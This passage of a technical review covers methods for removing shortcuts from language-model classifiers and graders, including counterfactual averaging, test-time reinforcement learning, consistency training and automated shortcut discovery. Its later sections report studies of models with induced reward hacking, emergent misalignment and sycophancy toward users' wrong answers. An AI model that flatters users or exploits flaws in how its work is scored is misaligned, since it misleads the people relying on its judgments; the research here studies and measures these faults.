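L(x) = Π_t p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

Matton and colleagues weight each version by its share of the total, L(x_z) / Σ_z′ L(x_z′). Proposition 2 states that these likelihood weights equal the best weights under two assumptions:

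- *The likelihoods are right.* L(x) is the probability of x in the training distribution.
- *The edits are equally typical.* Given the content and the value of the feature, the version the editor writes is as probable for one value as for another. In symbols, P(X = x_z | C, Z = z) is the same for every z.

The likelihood of a version is then P(X = x_z | C, Z = z) × P(C, Z = z). The first factor is the same for all versions, so dividing by the total cancels it and leaves P(Z = z | C).

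In the grading example, the user's remark comes at the end, so the versions share everything before it, and the probability of the shared part also cancels. The weight on approval is the model's probability that an approving remark follows this working, relative to the other remarks. A model trained to predict whole submissions could learn that approval tends to follow sound working. An untuned model's weights would also reflect how common each remark is in ordinary text, which has nothing to do with the solution.

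The second assumption is harder to satisfy in biographies, because signs of gender are spread through the text. Suppose 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in training were men, and that a person's duties justify an 80% chance of "attorney". The man's version should get a weight of 0.77. If the editor gives the man a name that is a tenth as common among men as the woman's name is among women, the likelihood of his version falls by a factor of ten. Its weight then drops to 0.25, and the weighted average probability of "attorney" falls from 0.80 to 0.38, which changes the prediction to "paralegal".

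### Three checks that need no labels

Wrong weights can damage the ranking, while equal weights, in theory, harm only calibration. Matton and colleagues therefore use likelihood weights only if a batch of unlabelled inputs passes three checks, and otherwise use equal weights. They call this procedure *Select-CTTA*.

*Shortcut strength* is the average change in the model's log-odds when the editor switches the feature from one value to another, using the pair of values that gives the largest change. It must be at least 0.5, which is enough to move a prediction from 50% to 62%. Any weighted average lies between the lowest and highest predictions, so the choice of weights hardly matters if those are close. For a symmetrical two-valued feature, a well-trained model's shortcut strength would be below 0.5 if the feature matched the label less than about 56% of the time in training.

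*Weight collapse* means nearly all the weight goes to the same value for most inputs. The procedure takes the median weight of each value over the batch and rejects the likelihood weights if any median exceeds 0.8. It applies a similar limit within the pair of values that differ most. A collapse may mean that the editor writes more natural text for one value, but it may also be legitimate. If nearly all the solutions in a batch were clearly correct, the best weight on approval would be above 0.9 for most of them. Matton and colleagues therefore advise raising the limit when labels are known to be unbalanced.

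*Alignment* checks whether the likelihoods and the verdicts encode the same correlation. In the two-remark example, the best weight on approval is 0.05 + 0.9p, where p is the right probability that the solution is correct, so the weight should rise with p. The model's average log-odds over the versions give the same ranking as p. The procedure therefore requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between those log-odds and the weight on approval.

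The checks can miss an error that affects every biography in the same way. If the editor made every man's version a third as probable as it should be, a typical weight of 0.50 would fall to 0.25, which is still within the permitted range. The order of the weights wouldn't change either, because they would all fall together. The checks also need a batch of inputs, so someone with a single input has to use equal weights.

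Matton and colleagues fixed all three thresholds before running the checks on any experiment and did not tune them afterward. Choosing the thresholds with test labels would defeat the purpose of a method for users who have no such labels.

### Results for fine-tuned models

The maths test contained 1,300 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The occupation test contained 582 biographies, half of attorneys and half of paralegals, with the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal" removed. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned each of their six models twice, once to predict every token of the text as well as the label, and once to predict only the label.

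The table shows average AUROC on the reversed test, with calibration error in brackets. "Balanced training" refers to the models fine-tuned on balanced data, without rewriting.

| Method | Maths, trained on all tokens | Maths, trained on labels only | Occupation, trained on all tokens | Occupation, trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 (0.894) | 0.077 (0.893) | 0.271 (0.572) | 0.378 (0.506) |
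| Equal weights | 0.700 (0.153) | 0.676 (0.155) | 0.913 (0.176) | 0.945 (0.151) |
| Likelihood weights | 0.745 (0.141) | 0.654 (0.315) | 0.930 (0.051) | 0.814 (0.229) |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 (0.152) | 0.676 (0.155) | 0.930 (0.051) | 0.945 (0.151) |
| Balanced training | 0.688 (0.132) | 0.791 (0.066) | 0.938 (0.067) | 0.945 (0.078) |

Rewriting removes most of the damage in all four settings. On occupation, it ranks the biographies about as well as balanced training does. On maths with training on labels only, it ranks examples much less well than balanced training (0.676 compared with 0.791), and the accuracy gap is wider (52.1% compared with 71.5%).

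We would expect accuracy near 50% and an AUROC near 0.70 if the equal-weight average passes too many solutions, as it does for the ideal model described above. A user who knew that about half of the solutions were correct could recover some of the lost accuracy by passing only the top-scoring half.

Likelihood weights helped when the model had been trained to predict the whole text and hurt when it had been trained to predict only the labels. This fits the theory, because training on labels alone doesn't teach the model which remarks accompany which solutions. Select-CTTA selected equal weights for every model trained only on labels and mostly selected likelihood weights for the others, without using any information about how the models had been trained.

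In theory, equal weights and the best weights give the same AUROC for an ideal model, but on maths, likelihood weights scored 0.745 and equal weights scored 0.700. Likelihood weights also beat balanced training, which scored 0.688. Matton and colleagues suggest that the likelihood weights contain information about the label that the verdicts lack.

In a variation on the earlier example, the two versions still score 0.174 and 0.987, which implies an 80% chance that the solution is correct, but the probabilities of the remarks imply only 20%. The weight on approval is then 0.23, and the weighted average is 0.36, between the two estimates. Combining the estimates can improve the ranking if they make different errors, but it makes the ranking worse if the remark probabilities are mostly noise.

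### Stronger and weaker shortcuts

Proposition 3 holds for a shortcut of any strength, so an ideal model with equal weights would have the same AUROC however strong the training correlation was. This does not always hold for the models trained only on labels. The table gives their AUROC on maths at three shortcut strengths, with each model tested on data that reverses its training correlation. At a strength of 0.50, the remark carries no information about the label.

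| Method | Strength 0.50 | Strength 0.75 | Strength 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.783 | 0.585 | 0.077 |
| Equal weights | 0.783 | 0.796 | 0.676 |
| Balanced training | 0.788 | 0.790 | 0.791 |

When the remark predicts the label 75% of the time in training, rewriting the inputs fully corrects for the shortcut. At 95% it does not, probably because these models learned less about judging solutions, and removing the remark's influence at test time can't make up for that. The remark alone already predicts the label so well that learning to judge the working can reduce the training loss only a little further.

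The models trained on all tokens don't show the same drop. Their AUROC with equal weights was 0.724, 0.721 and 0.700, so training on the text may have preserved some ability to judge it. But each figure comes from models trained with a single random seed, and some look erratic. On occupation, models trained only on labels scored 0.951, 0.886 and 0.945 with equal weights at the three shortcut strengths, and there is no obvious reason why the medium shortcut would do the most damage.

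### When the correlation does not reverse

A complete reversal of the correlation between feature and label is the most favourable test for any method that ignores the feature. Matton and colleagues also tested the same solutions and biographies with no correlation, and with the same correlation as in training. The table shows AUROC, and "fine-tuned" refers to the models trained on all tokens.

| Models and task | Method | Reversed | No correlation | As in training |
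|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, maths | No correction | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 |
| | Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Fine-tuned, occupation | No correction | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 |
| | Select-CTTA | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.921 |
| Untuned, maths | No correction | 0.113 | 0.549 | 0.948 |
| | Select-CTTA | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Untuned, occupation | No correction | 0.762 | 0.789 | 0.814 |
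| | Select-CTTA | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.792 |

The corrected scores on maths are identical in all three tests because the edits follow a fixed rule, but the fine-tuned models' scores on occupation vary slightly because a language model writes the edits.

If the correlation persists, correcting for it would lower the fine-tuned models' AUROC on maths by 0.236. The middle column is a better guide for a user who doesn't know which way the correlation will go. In that column, the correction raises the fine-tuned models' AUROC by 0.16 on maths and 0.18 on occupation, but the untuned models' by only 0.06 and 0.003.

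### Results for untuned models

Most users have a model that isn't fine-tuned on their task. Select-CTTA weighted the predictions equally for every untuned model, so for these users it is equivalent to a plain average. The table gives results on the reversed test, including those for the competing methods discussed below.

| Method | Maths AUROC | Maths calibration error | Occupation AUROC | Occupation calibration error |
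|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.113 | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.235 |
| Batch calibration, per feature value | 0.489 | 0.323 | 0.564 | 0.315 |
| Contextual calibration, per feature value | 0.187 | 0.596 | 0.806 | 0.293 |
| Out-of-context prompting | 0.552 | 0.242 | 0.777 | 0.214 |
| Feature removed | 0.619 | 0.363 | 0.785 | 0.218 |
| Equal weights | 0.609 | 0.152 | 0.792 | 0.215 |
| Likelihood weights | 0.621 | 0.364 | 0.793 | 0.222 |

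AUROC rises most on maths, from 0.113 to 0.609, but 0.609 is still not far above chance. The remark's effect had obscured that these models are not good at checking mathematics. On occupation, the gain from 0.762 to 0.792 is small because the untuned models already relied little on gender.

Deleting the remark, as System 2 Attention does, gives about the same ranking as averaging three versions and takes one query instead of three. However, averaging improves calibration on maths, cutting calibration error from 0.363 to 0.152. An untuned model tends to assign high confidence to its verdict on each version, and averaging contradictory verdicts moves the score toward the middle.

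The resulting probabilities still can't be used as they are. With equal weights, the average logistic loss is 0.825 on maths and 1.734 on occupation, both worse than the 0.693 of a model that always answers 50%. Averaging over genders doesn't correct overconfidence that has other causes.

### Why calibrating the labels is not enough

Two established methods correct a model's general preference for certain labels without labelled data. *Contextual calibration*, from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), estimates the preference by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and adjusts the output so that every label would get the same score on this input. *Batch calibration* instead averages the model's log-probability for each label over a batch of real inputs and subtracts that average from every prediction.

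Both can correct the fault they were designed for. In *Batch Calibration*, the method raised the average accuracy of one version of Google's PaLM 2 on 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%, and about ten unlabelled inputs were enough to estimate the correction. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that batch calibration also repairs nearly all cases of a labelling failure in diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining it. Contextual calibration fails to repair this problem.

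Neither method can weaken a shortcut in a two-label task, because each adds the same amount to the log-odds of every input and so leaves the ranking unchanged. In experiments by Matton and colleagues, both methods left AUROC unchanged to three decimal places.

Matton and colleagues therefore built stronger versions that estimate a separate correction for each value of the feature. With batch calibration, this approach fails when the feature and the label are correlated in the test data. Suppose the working adds 1.39 to the log-odds of every correct solution and subtracts 1.39 from those of every incorrect one, while an approving remark adds 2.94 and a disapproving one subtracts 2.94. In the reversed test, only 5% of approved solutions are correct, so the working lowers their average log-odds by 1.25, to 2.94 − 1.25 = 1.69. Subtracting 1.69 from each approved solution's log-odds removes the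 effect of the remark, but it also cancels the 1.25 reduction that correctly reflected the poor quality of these solutions. The opposite happens to the disapproved solutions.

After this correction, an incorrect solution with approval has log-odds of −0.14, and a correct one with disapproval has 0.14. The gap should be 2.77 but is only 0.28, so a little noise can change the ranking. This would explain why the separate correction lowered the untuned models' AUROC on occupation from 0.762 to 0.564, although AUROC stayed at 0.791 when gender and occupation were uncorrelated.

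Contextual calibration needs an uninformative input for each value of the feature. For maths, Matton and colleagues kept the problem and the remark but replaced the working with "[solution omitted]". Dividing by the odds without the working, a seemingly plausible substitute for prompt tuning, did badly, with an AUROC of only 0.187 for the untuned models and 0.111 for those fine-tuned on all tokens. The remark's effect when the solution is missing was evidently a poor guide to its effect when the solution is present.

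For the occupation task, they wrote ten short biographies that mention no work, each in a male and a female version. The correction had the highest AUROC of any method on the untuned models, 0.806 compared with 0.792 for equal weights. It was also slightly ahead on the models fine-tuned on all tokens, at 0.933 compared with 0.930 for Select-CTTA.

But that lead comes from overcorrecting. Without correction, the untuned models' AUROC is 0.762 when the test reverses the training correlation and 0.814 when it preserves it. With correction, the figures are 0.806 and 0.765, so the corrected model relies on gender in the opposite direction, which helps only when the test reverses the correlation. On the reversed test, its calibration error was also higher than without correction, and its accuracy was slightly lower, at 65.3% compared with 66.9%.

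### Out-of-context prompting, tested again

Matton and colleagues retested Cotta and Maddison's method, using the published procedure and prompts but averaging the probabilities from the three rewritings instead of taking a majority vote. They measured ranking and calibration, whereas the original experiments measured bias. Compared with the uncorrected models, the method improved results from 0.113 to 0.552 on maths and from 0.762 to 0.777 on occupation. Equal weights did better on both.

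Three differences could explain the gap on maths. First, out-of-context prompting draws the remark at random in each of its three rounds, so all three rounds use the same remark one time in nine, while equal weighting uses every remark once. Second, the model has to rewrite the whole submission under this method, which may disturb the working, whereas a fixed rule changes only the final sentence. Third, the model has to preserve its own guess at the label, and a sycophantic grader's guess largely repeats the user's opinion.

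The comparison doesn't show which difference matters most. On occupation, the methods also used different editors. The small models had to write their own edits for out-of-context prompting, while Claude Opus wrote the edits for counterfactual test-time augmentation. A lead of 0.015 is modest given such a strong editor. When gender and occupation were uncorrelated, out-of-context prompting scored slightly below the uncorrected models, at 0.781 compared with 0.789.

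### More than two labels

The ranking guarantee covers only two labels. Suppose a model chooses between attorney, paralegal and clerk, and 95% of the paralegals in its training data were women, while attorneys and clerks were evenly split. One biography is equally likely to describe an attorney or a paralegal. The model gives "attorney" 91% when the biography is written about a man and 34% when it is written about a woman, so equal weights give 63%. Another biography has a 55% chance of describing an attorney and a 45% chance of describing a clerk. Gender doesn't distinguish those two jobs, so both versions score 55%. Equal weights therefore rank the first biography higher for "attorney", although it is less likely to describe one.

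Equal weights therefore rank the first biography above the second for "attorney", although the first has the lower true probability. The formula for the best weights still holds with three labels, but a user without good estimates of those weights can no longer be sure that a plain average gets the order right.

### What the editor has to know and do

The user must know the feature and all of its values. Averaging over remarks does not correct a grader that also favours long solutions, and Matton and colleagues leave the discovery of unknown shortcuts to future work. The known feature was also unusually easy to edit in the maths experiment, whereas a real user might mention in the middle of a proof that a friend had already checked it.

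Changing gender took a much more elaborate process. Claude Opus changed pronouns, names, titles and other signs of gender and left everything else alone. Claude Sonnet then judged each rewrite, and Opus could correct a rejected one once. Five automatic checks followed, including one that the rewrite was 0.75 to 1.30 times as long as the original. The paralegal half of the test set contains only biographies that Opus could rewrite in male, female and neutral versions, so the results don't cover the ones it couldn't.

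The editor had also altered most of the test biographies. Paralegals in the source data are mostly women, so Matton and colleagues had to change the gender in at least 456 of the 582 biographies to create the reversed correlation. Before this editing, 84% of the paralegals were women and 84% of the attorneys were men, matching the correlation in the models' training data. Any trace of the original gender that the editor missed, such as a women's sports team, would therefore point to the right occupation. Such traces could raise the scores of every method on this test, including those without correction. In natural text with a reversed correlation, such details would point to the wrong occupation.

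## When a model is trained to agree with itself

*Consistency training* changes the model itself, unlike averaging over edited inputs, which only combines the model's predictions. It trains the model to give matching outputs for different versions of an input, using the model's own outputs as the target instead of labels. This makes it attractive for removing shortcuts after training, but the outputs can agree on a wrong answer.

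Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

minimise E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ],

where x is an input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of varying it or of sampling an answer, f is the model's output or internal state, and d measures how far apart two of these are. The effect on a shortcut depends on what τ varies. If τ changes the user's remark, a loss of zero means that the grader's verdict doesn't depend on the remark, though a grader that passes every solution also achieves this. If τ only rewords the instructions or draws another random sample, every version contains the same remark. A grader that always follows the remark then has zero loss, and training has nothing to correct.

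### What a majority vote does to a shortcut

Many consistency methods use the model's most common answer as the target. Suppose that a submission carries a misleading remark, and that the grader follows the remark in 60% of its samples and judges correctly in the other 40%. The shortcut verdict wins a vote of three if at least two samples give it, which happens with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

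| Share of single samples | Wins a vote of 3 | Wins a vote of 5 | Wins a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | About 95% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | About 5% |

Suppose each round of training made the grader's single answers as lopsided as its votes of three had been. Over four rounds, the shortcut's share would rise from 60% to 64.8%, 71.6%, 80.3% and then 89.9%. A shortcut that began at 40% would shrink to 10.1%. Like entropy minimisation, voting strengthens whatever the model already favours, so it reduces a shortcut's share only if that share starts below half.

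Training a model to agree with itself can raise average accuracy while lowering worst-group accuracy. Suppose the remark is right for 90 of 100 submissions, and the grader gives the right verdict 90% of the time when the remark is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If training makes the grader always give its majority verdict on each submission, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first 90 submissions and falls to zero on the other ten. Average accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, while worst-group accuracy falls from 40% to zero.

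Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in a voted label. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the model's more frequent answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a finite vote picks the less frequent answer. The chance that the voted label is wrong is then

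U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

In the 60% example, B is 1 and V is 0.352 for a vote of three, so U is 0.648. The proof shows that V falls exponentially as the number of votes grows, which makes the label more likely to be right when B is 0 and more likely to be wrong when B is 1. Wang and colleagues add that one generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one.

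### Test-time reinforcement learning

*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) trains a language model on such votes. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply it to the questions of a benchmark without their answers:

1. Sample 64 answers to each question.
2. Take the most common answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the weights to make rewarded answers more likely, using 32 of the 64 samples.
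5. Repeat with the updated model, for 10 to 80 rounds depending on the benchmark.

The gains on mathematics are large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. Training on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so the model wasn't merely memorising its own votes. But its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The other five models in the main comparison gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points on it.

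Votes can train a model that is right only 12.9% of the time, partly because wrong answers to open questions tend to differ from one another. Suppose 20% of the samples give the same wrong answer, 10% give the right one and 70% give various other wrong answers. The voted label is wrong, but 70% of the samples still get the correct reward, which is zero. When a grader can give only two verdicts, a wrong label makes every reward wrong. GPQA, with four options, falls somewhere between these cases, which may partly explain the small gains there.

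Several studies examine how TTRL fails. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward, so its share of the vote grows each round. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating wrong labels as a fixed property when the damage develops during training. Recovery becomes difficult because training can't reward an answer that doesn't appear. Once the right answer makes up only 1% of samples, a batch of 64 contains no right answer about half of the time.

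The update rule can make this worse. Zuo and colleagues' algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. If a fraction f of the answers is rewarded, the usual normalisation multiplies the update for each of them by √((1 − f)/f), which is 3 when f is 10% and 0.33 when f is 90%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that a weak and possibly wrong consensus can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the model.

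*What If Consensus Lies?* rewards an answer only when the votes are concentrated on it and well separated from the alternatives. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects more generally that voting discards information, since a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split give the same label. Wang and colleagues make the updates more cautious when the votes are divided, and their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

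None of these remedies would stop a strong shortcut. If 95% of the grader's samples follow the user's remark, the votes are highly concentrated, so the grader would learn from them with full confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses only the randomness of a finite vote. Checking answers with an external tool is more promising because a calculator's result, for example, doesn't depend on what the user thinks of the solution, but no such tool can decide whether a comment is toxic.

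### Agreement across phrasings

Voting over different phrasings of a task can improve accuracy when the phrasing misleads the model. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati et al., 2025) puts each example into 4 to 15 templates that ask for the same thing in different words. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, the model is trained to give that answer under every template. Another loss pulls the predictions from dissenting or uncertain templates towards the average prediction of the templates that most confidently chose the majority answer. Examples without a majority answer don't contribute to training.

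They tested the method on 11 datasets for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the right ending for a story. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, *agreement*, the chance that two random templates give the same answer, rose by 11.62 percentage points on average. F1 rose by 8.94 points, and its standard deviation across templates fell by 3.29. The vote accounts for most of the F1 gain, since training on the voted labels alone raised F1 by 8.36 points. An earlier method, which pulls every template's prediction towards the others without a vote, raised F1 by only 1.40 points and slightly lowered agreement.

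The gains depend on the majority answer usually being right. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the untrained model's agreement was already 85.0%, but its F1 was only 11.5. It probably gave the same label to nearly every example. Training raised agreement to 87.0% and lowered F1 to 10.0. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, agreement rose by 0.9 points and F1 fell by 0.7. Hejabi and colleagues attribute such failures to unreliable majority answers in tasks where the original model was weak.

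The prompt templates change the instructions but not the text. A negation word that misleads the model about whether one sentence follows from another would therefore appear in every version and still influence the label chosen by vote. The experiments show that voting can reduce sensitivity to how the instructions are worded, which is a kind of spurious feature, but they don't test spurious features in the text.

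Hejabi and colleagues' method is a form of training, but Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025) pursue the same objective at test time in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*. For a single question about an image, they make several versions of the question or the image and take one to four gradient steps. One loss makes the predicted word distributions more alike across versions, and another pulls every version towards the most common answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL when the method used the number of steps that gave the highest agreement.

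| What varies | Consistency, before | Consistency, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 65.8% | 93.6% | 66.7% | 72.1% |
| Style of the image | 61.7% | 99.1% | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| Covering over part of the image | 34.6% | 99.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% |

On restyled images, the model became almost perfectly consistent, but more than three quarters of its answers still didn't match the reference. The accuracy measure compares strings, so it may reject some correct answers, but this applies both before and after adaptation. Chou and colleagues warn that adapting to a single input may not correct a model's systematic biases.

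### Training on models with known faults

Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested what consistency training does to a fault that is already in the model. They first fine-tuned a model to have one of four faults, then applied a consistency method to prompts it hadn't trained on, and measured the fault before and after. The faults were:

- *Reward hacking:* the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.
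- *Emergent misalignment:* after training on risky financial advice, the model gives harmful answers on other subjects too.
- *Spurious correlation:* the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- *Sycophancy:* the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

The models also learned sycophancy as a shortcut, from about 20 examples in which the user's answer was always right. Agreeing with the user worked on those examples, but the models then agreed with the user's wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average.

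Five of the seven consistency methods generate labels, on which the model then trains:

- *Self-confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- *Diverse decoding* produces three answers by different sampling procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in at least one of two other formats.
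- *Self-refinement* has the model revise its own draft.
- *Self-rewarding* has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of it.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) trains the model to respond to the cued prompt as it does to the clean one. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) trains the model's internal representations of the cued prompt to match those of the clean one.

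These experiments test post-training, not any test-time method. Africa and Mani train their models on hundreds of outputs, and the changes apply to every later prompt, whereas Chou and colleagues adjust a model for one question. The two approaches share an objective, so they may share a weakness, but the effects may differ in size.

The table shows the share of runs in which the fault became less common. The changes are in percentage points, and a negative number is an improvement.

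| Fault | Improved, all seven methods | Improved with ACT (average change) | Improved with BCT (average change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Africa and Mani report 602 runs on seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their tables add up to 682 because they list 160 runs of ACT and BCT, compared with 80 in the text.

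The methods that generate labels had no consistent effect on the spurious correlation, with 66 of 133 runs improving. None of them changed the average by as much as four points in the models of up to 20 billion parameters, but individual runs varied by around ten points in either direction. On average, ACT worsened the fault and BCT reduced it, but with 20 runs each, neither result is statistically significant.

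The even split also hides a difference between small and large models. With label-generating methods, the spurious correlation weakened in 46% of runs on models of up to 20 billion parameters, but in nine of the ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, where it fell by 25.5 points on average. In those large models, however, reward hacking grew by 23.0 points on average. Africa and Mani call the results at this size exploratory because they ran each combination only once.

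Sycophancy grew in most runs, but the result may not apply to the models most people use. Averaged over the label-generating methods, it grew by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani still recommend testing for sycophancy after consistency training, partly because developers increasingly fine-tune base models themselves.

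The results for ACT and BCT also depend on how the model answers the clean prompt. In these experiments, the models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so training copied the fault to the prompt with the cue. Africa and Mani say this is why their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, who applied the same kind of training to ordinary models. A grader's verdict without the remark is a good target if the grader judges solutions well in that case, but if it passes every solution, BCT would teach it to keep doing so.

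ACT and BCT may have achieved near-perfect results on reward hacking because they left models with too little general ability to exploit a scoring rule. Models trained with these methods averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, compared with about 52% for the label-generating methods. The size of this loss is uncertain, however, because the paper's tables of general ability don't fully agree with each other.

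Because Africa and Mani induced all four faults deliberately, the results may differ for faults that arise in ordinary training. The sycophancy came from about 20 examples of one kind of problem, while the grader's deference to users in earlier experiments was present before any fine-tuning. Language models also judged some of the outputs, which adds measurement error.

### Whether selecting answers causes the change

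These effects may occur because the methods select faulty answers more often than good ones. Africa and Mani's Proposition 3.2 gives a condition for this. Suppose a method samples k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as s rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and its chance of being faulty never falls as k grows. If η never rises as s rises, the chosen answer is no more likely to be faulty than a random one, and its chance of being faulty never rises as k grows.

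The proof compares the highest of k scores with a single score. The highest score is below any value t only if all k scores are, so

P(highest score ≤ t) = P(score ≤ t)ᵏ ≤ P(score ≤ t).

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers raises the average score, and if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, it also raises the rate of faults. Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 70% of the high-scoring answers and 50% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A random answer is sycophantic 60% of the time. The best of three has a high score with probability 87.5%, so it is sycophantic 67.5% of the time. Sampling more answers in one round can't raise this rate above 70%, whereas the share of a majority answer in repeated voting has no such limit.

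Africa and Mani found that selection of this kind couldn't explain most of their results. The rate of faults usually varied by less than ten points between the lowest and highest scores. On one model with induced reward hacking, training on a single unselected answer worked about as well as choosing among several, or better. The source of the labels mattered more. Replacing half of them with labels from an ordinary model of the same size increased the improvement, while labels from a 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated it.

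They therefore favour *distribution shift* as the main cause. The labels differ as a group from the model's usual outputs, for example in style, and training on them changes the model regardless of which answer the method picked for each prompt. As evidence, they trained models on one greedy answer per prompt (always taking the most probable next token), with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking decreased in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, similar to the results with the consistency methods.

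Sycophancy fits this account less well. Training on unselected answers lowered it by only 0.7 points on average, while the label-generating methods raised it by about four points. Africa and Mani conclude that selection or refinement contributes to the increase. But the sycophancy curves were also nearly flat, and their own proposition implies that selection should have little effect when the curve is flat. The two label-generating methods with the largest average increases, self-refinement and self-rewarding, don't choose among several answers. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of randomness, because most of the consistency methods sample their answers at random and the greedy baseline doesn't.

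Africa and Mani also suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that take a stable form. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacking took many forms. They compared the labels that an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts, and the labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This explanation is consistent with voting, in which the most common answer wins. It doesn't obviously explain the results for the spurious correlation, though, because "ambiance means positive" is as stable a rule as "the user is right", yet the spurious correlation grew no more often than it shrank.

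Anyone who can label a sample of outputs before training can still use Proposition 3.2 as a check. If the answers that a method scores highly follow the shortcut more often than the rest, selecting them will strengthen the shortcut. Finding that the rate is flat across scores is less reassuring, because sycophancy grew in these experiments even where the curve was nearly flat.

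## What a deployed system has to supply

An editor can change the user's remark only if somebody knows that the remark misleads the grader. Researchers supplied that knowledge when they tested out-of-context prompting and counterfactual averaging, but a company that deploys a classifier may have no list of the classifier's shortcuts. The company may also lack the access or budget that a method requires.

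### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers. Their system has four stages:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether a sentence contains a negation word.
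2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that accompany a particular label more often than chance would explain, in one part of the training data and again in another.
3. GPT-4o edits texts so that the pattern disappears and the meaning stays. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, confirms that the meaning survived. If removing the pattern clearly lowers the probability of the associated label, the classifier relies on it.
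4. The patterns that pass define groups of examples for retraining the classifier.

On MNLI, the first stage produced 625 candidates. Filters for duplicates, faulty code and weak statistics cut these to ten. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in the label's probability after removal | Which models rely on it |
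|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

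RoBERTa ignored three patterns that BERT used, so a correlation in the data doesn't establish that a given model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same conclusion from the pattern in the last row, which failed the test despite having the highest odds ratio of the ten. That is weaker evidence, because removing this pattern changed the probability by about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so it may have failed because there were too few examples.

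Showing that a classifier relies on a pattern doesn't show that the pattern is spurious, so someone still has to decide which patterns the classifier should ignore. On CivilComments, six of the ten selected patterns mention demographic groups, and together they cover six of the eight groups that human annotators had recorded. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", whose removal lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are much of what makes a comment toxic, and a classifier that ignored them would miss a lot of abuse.

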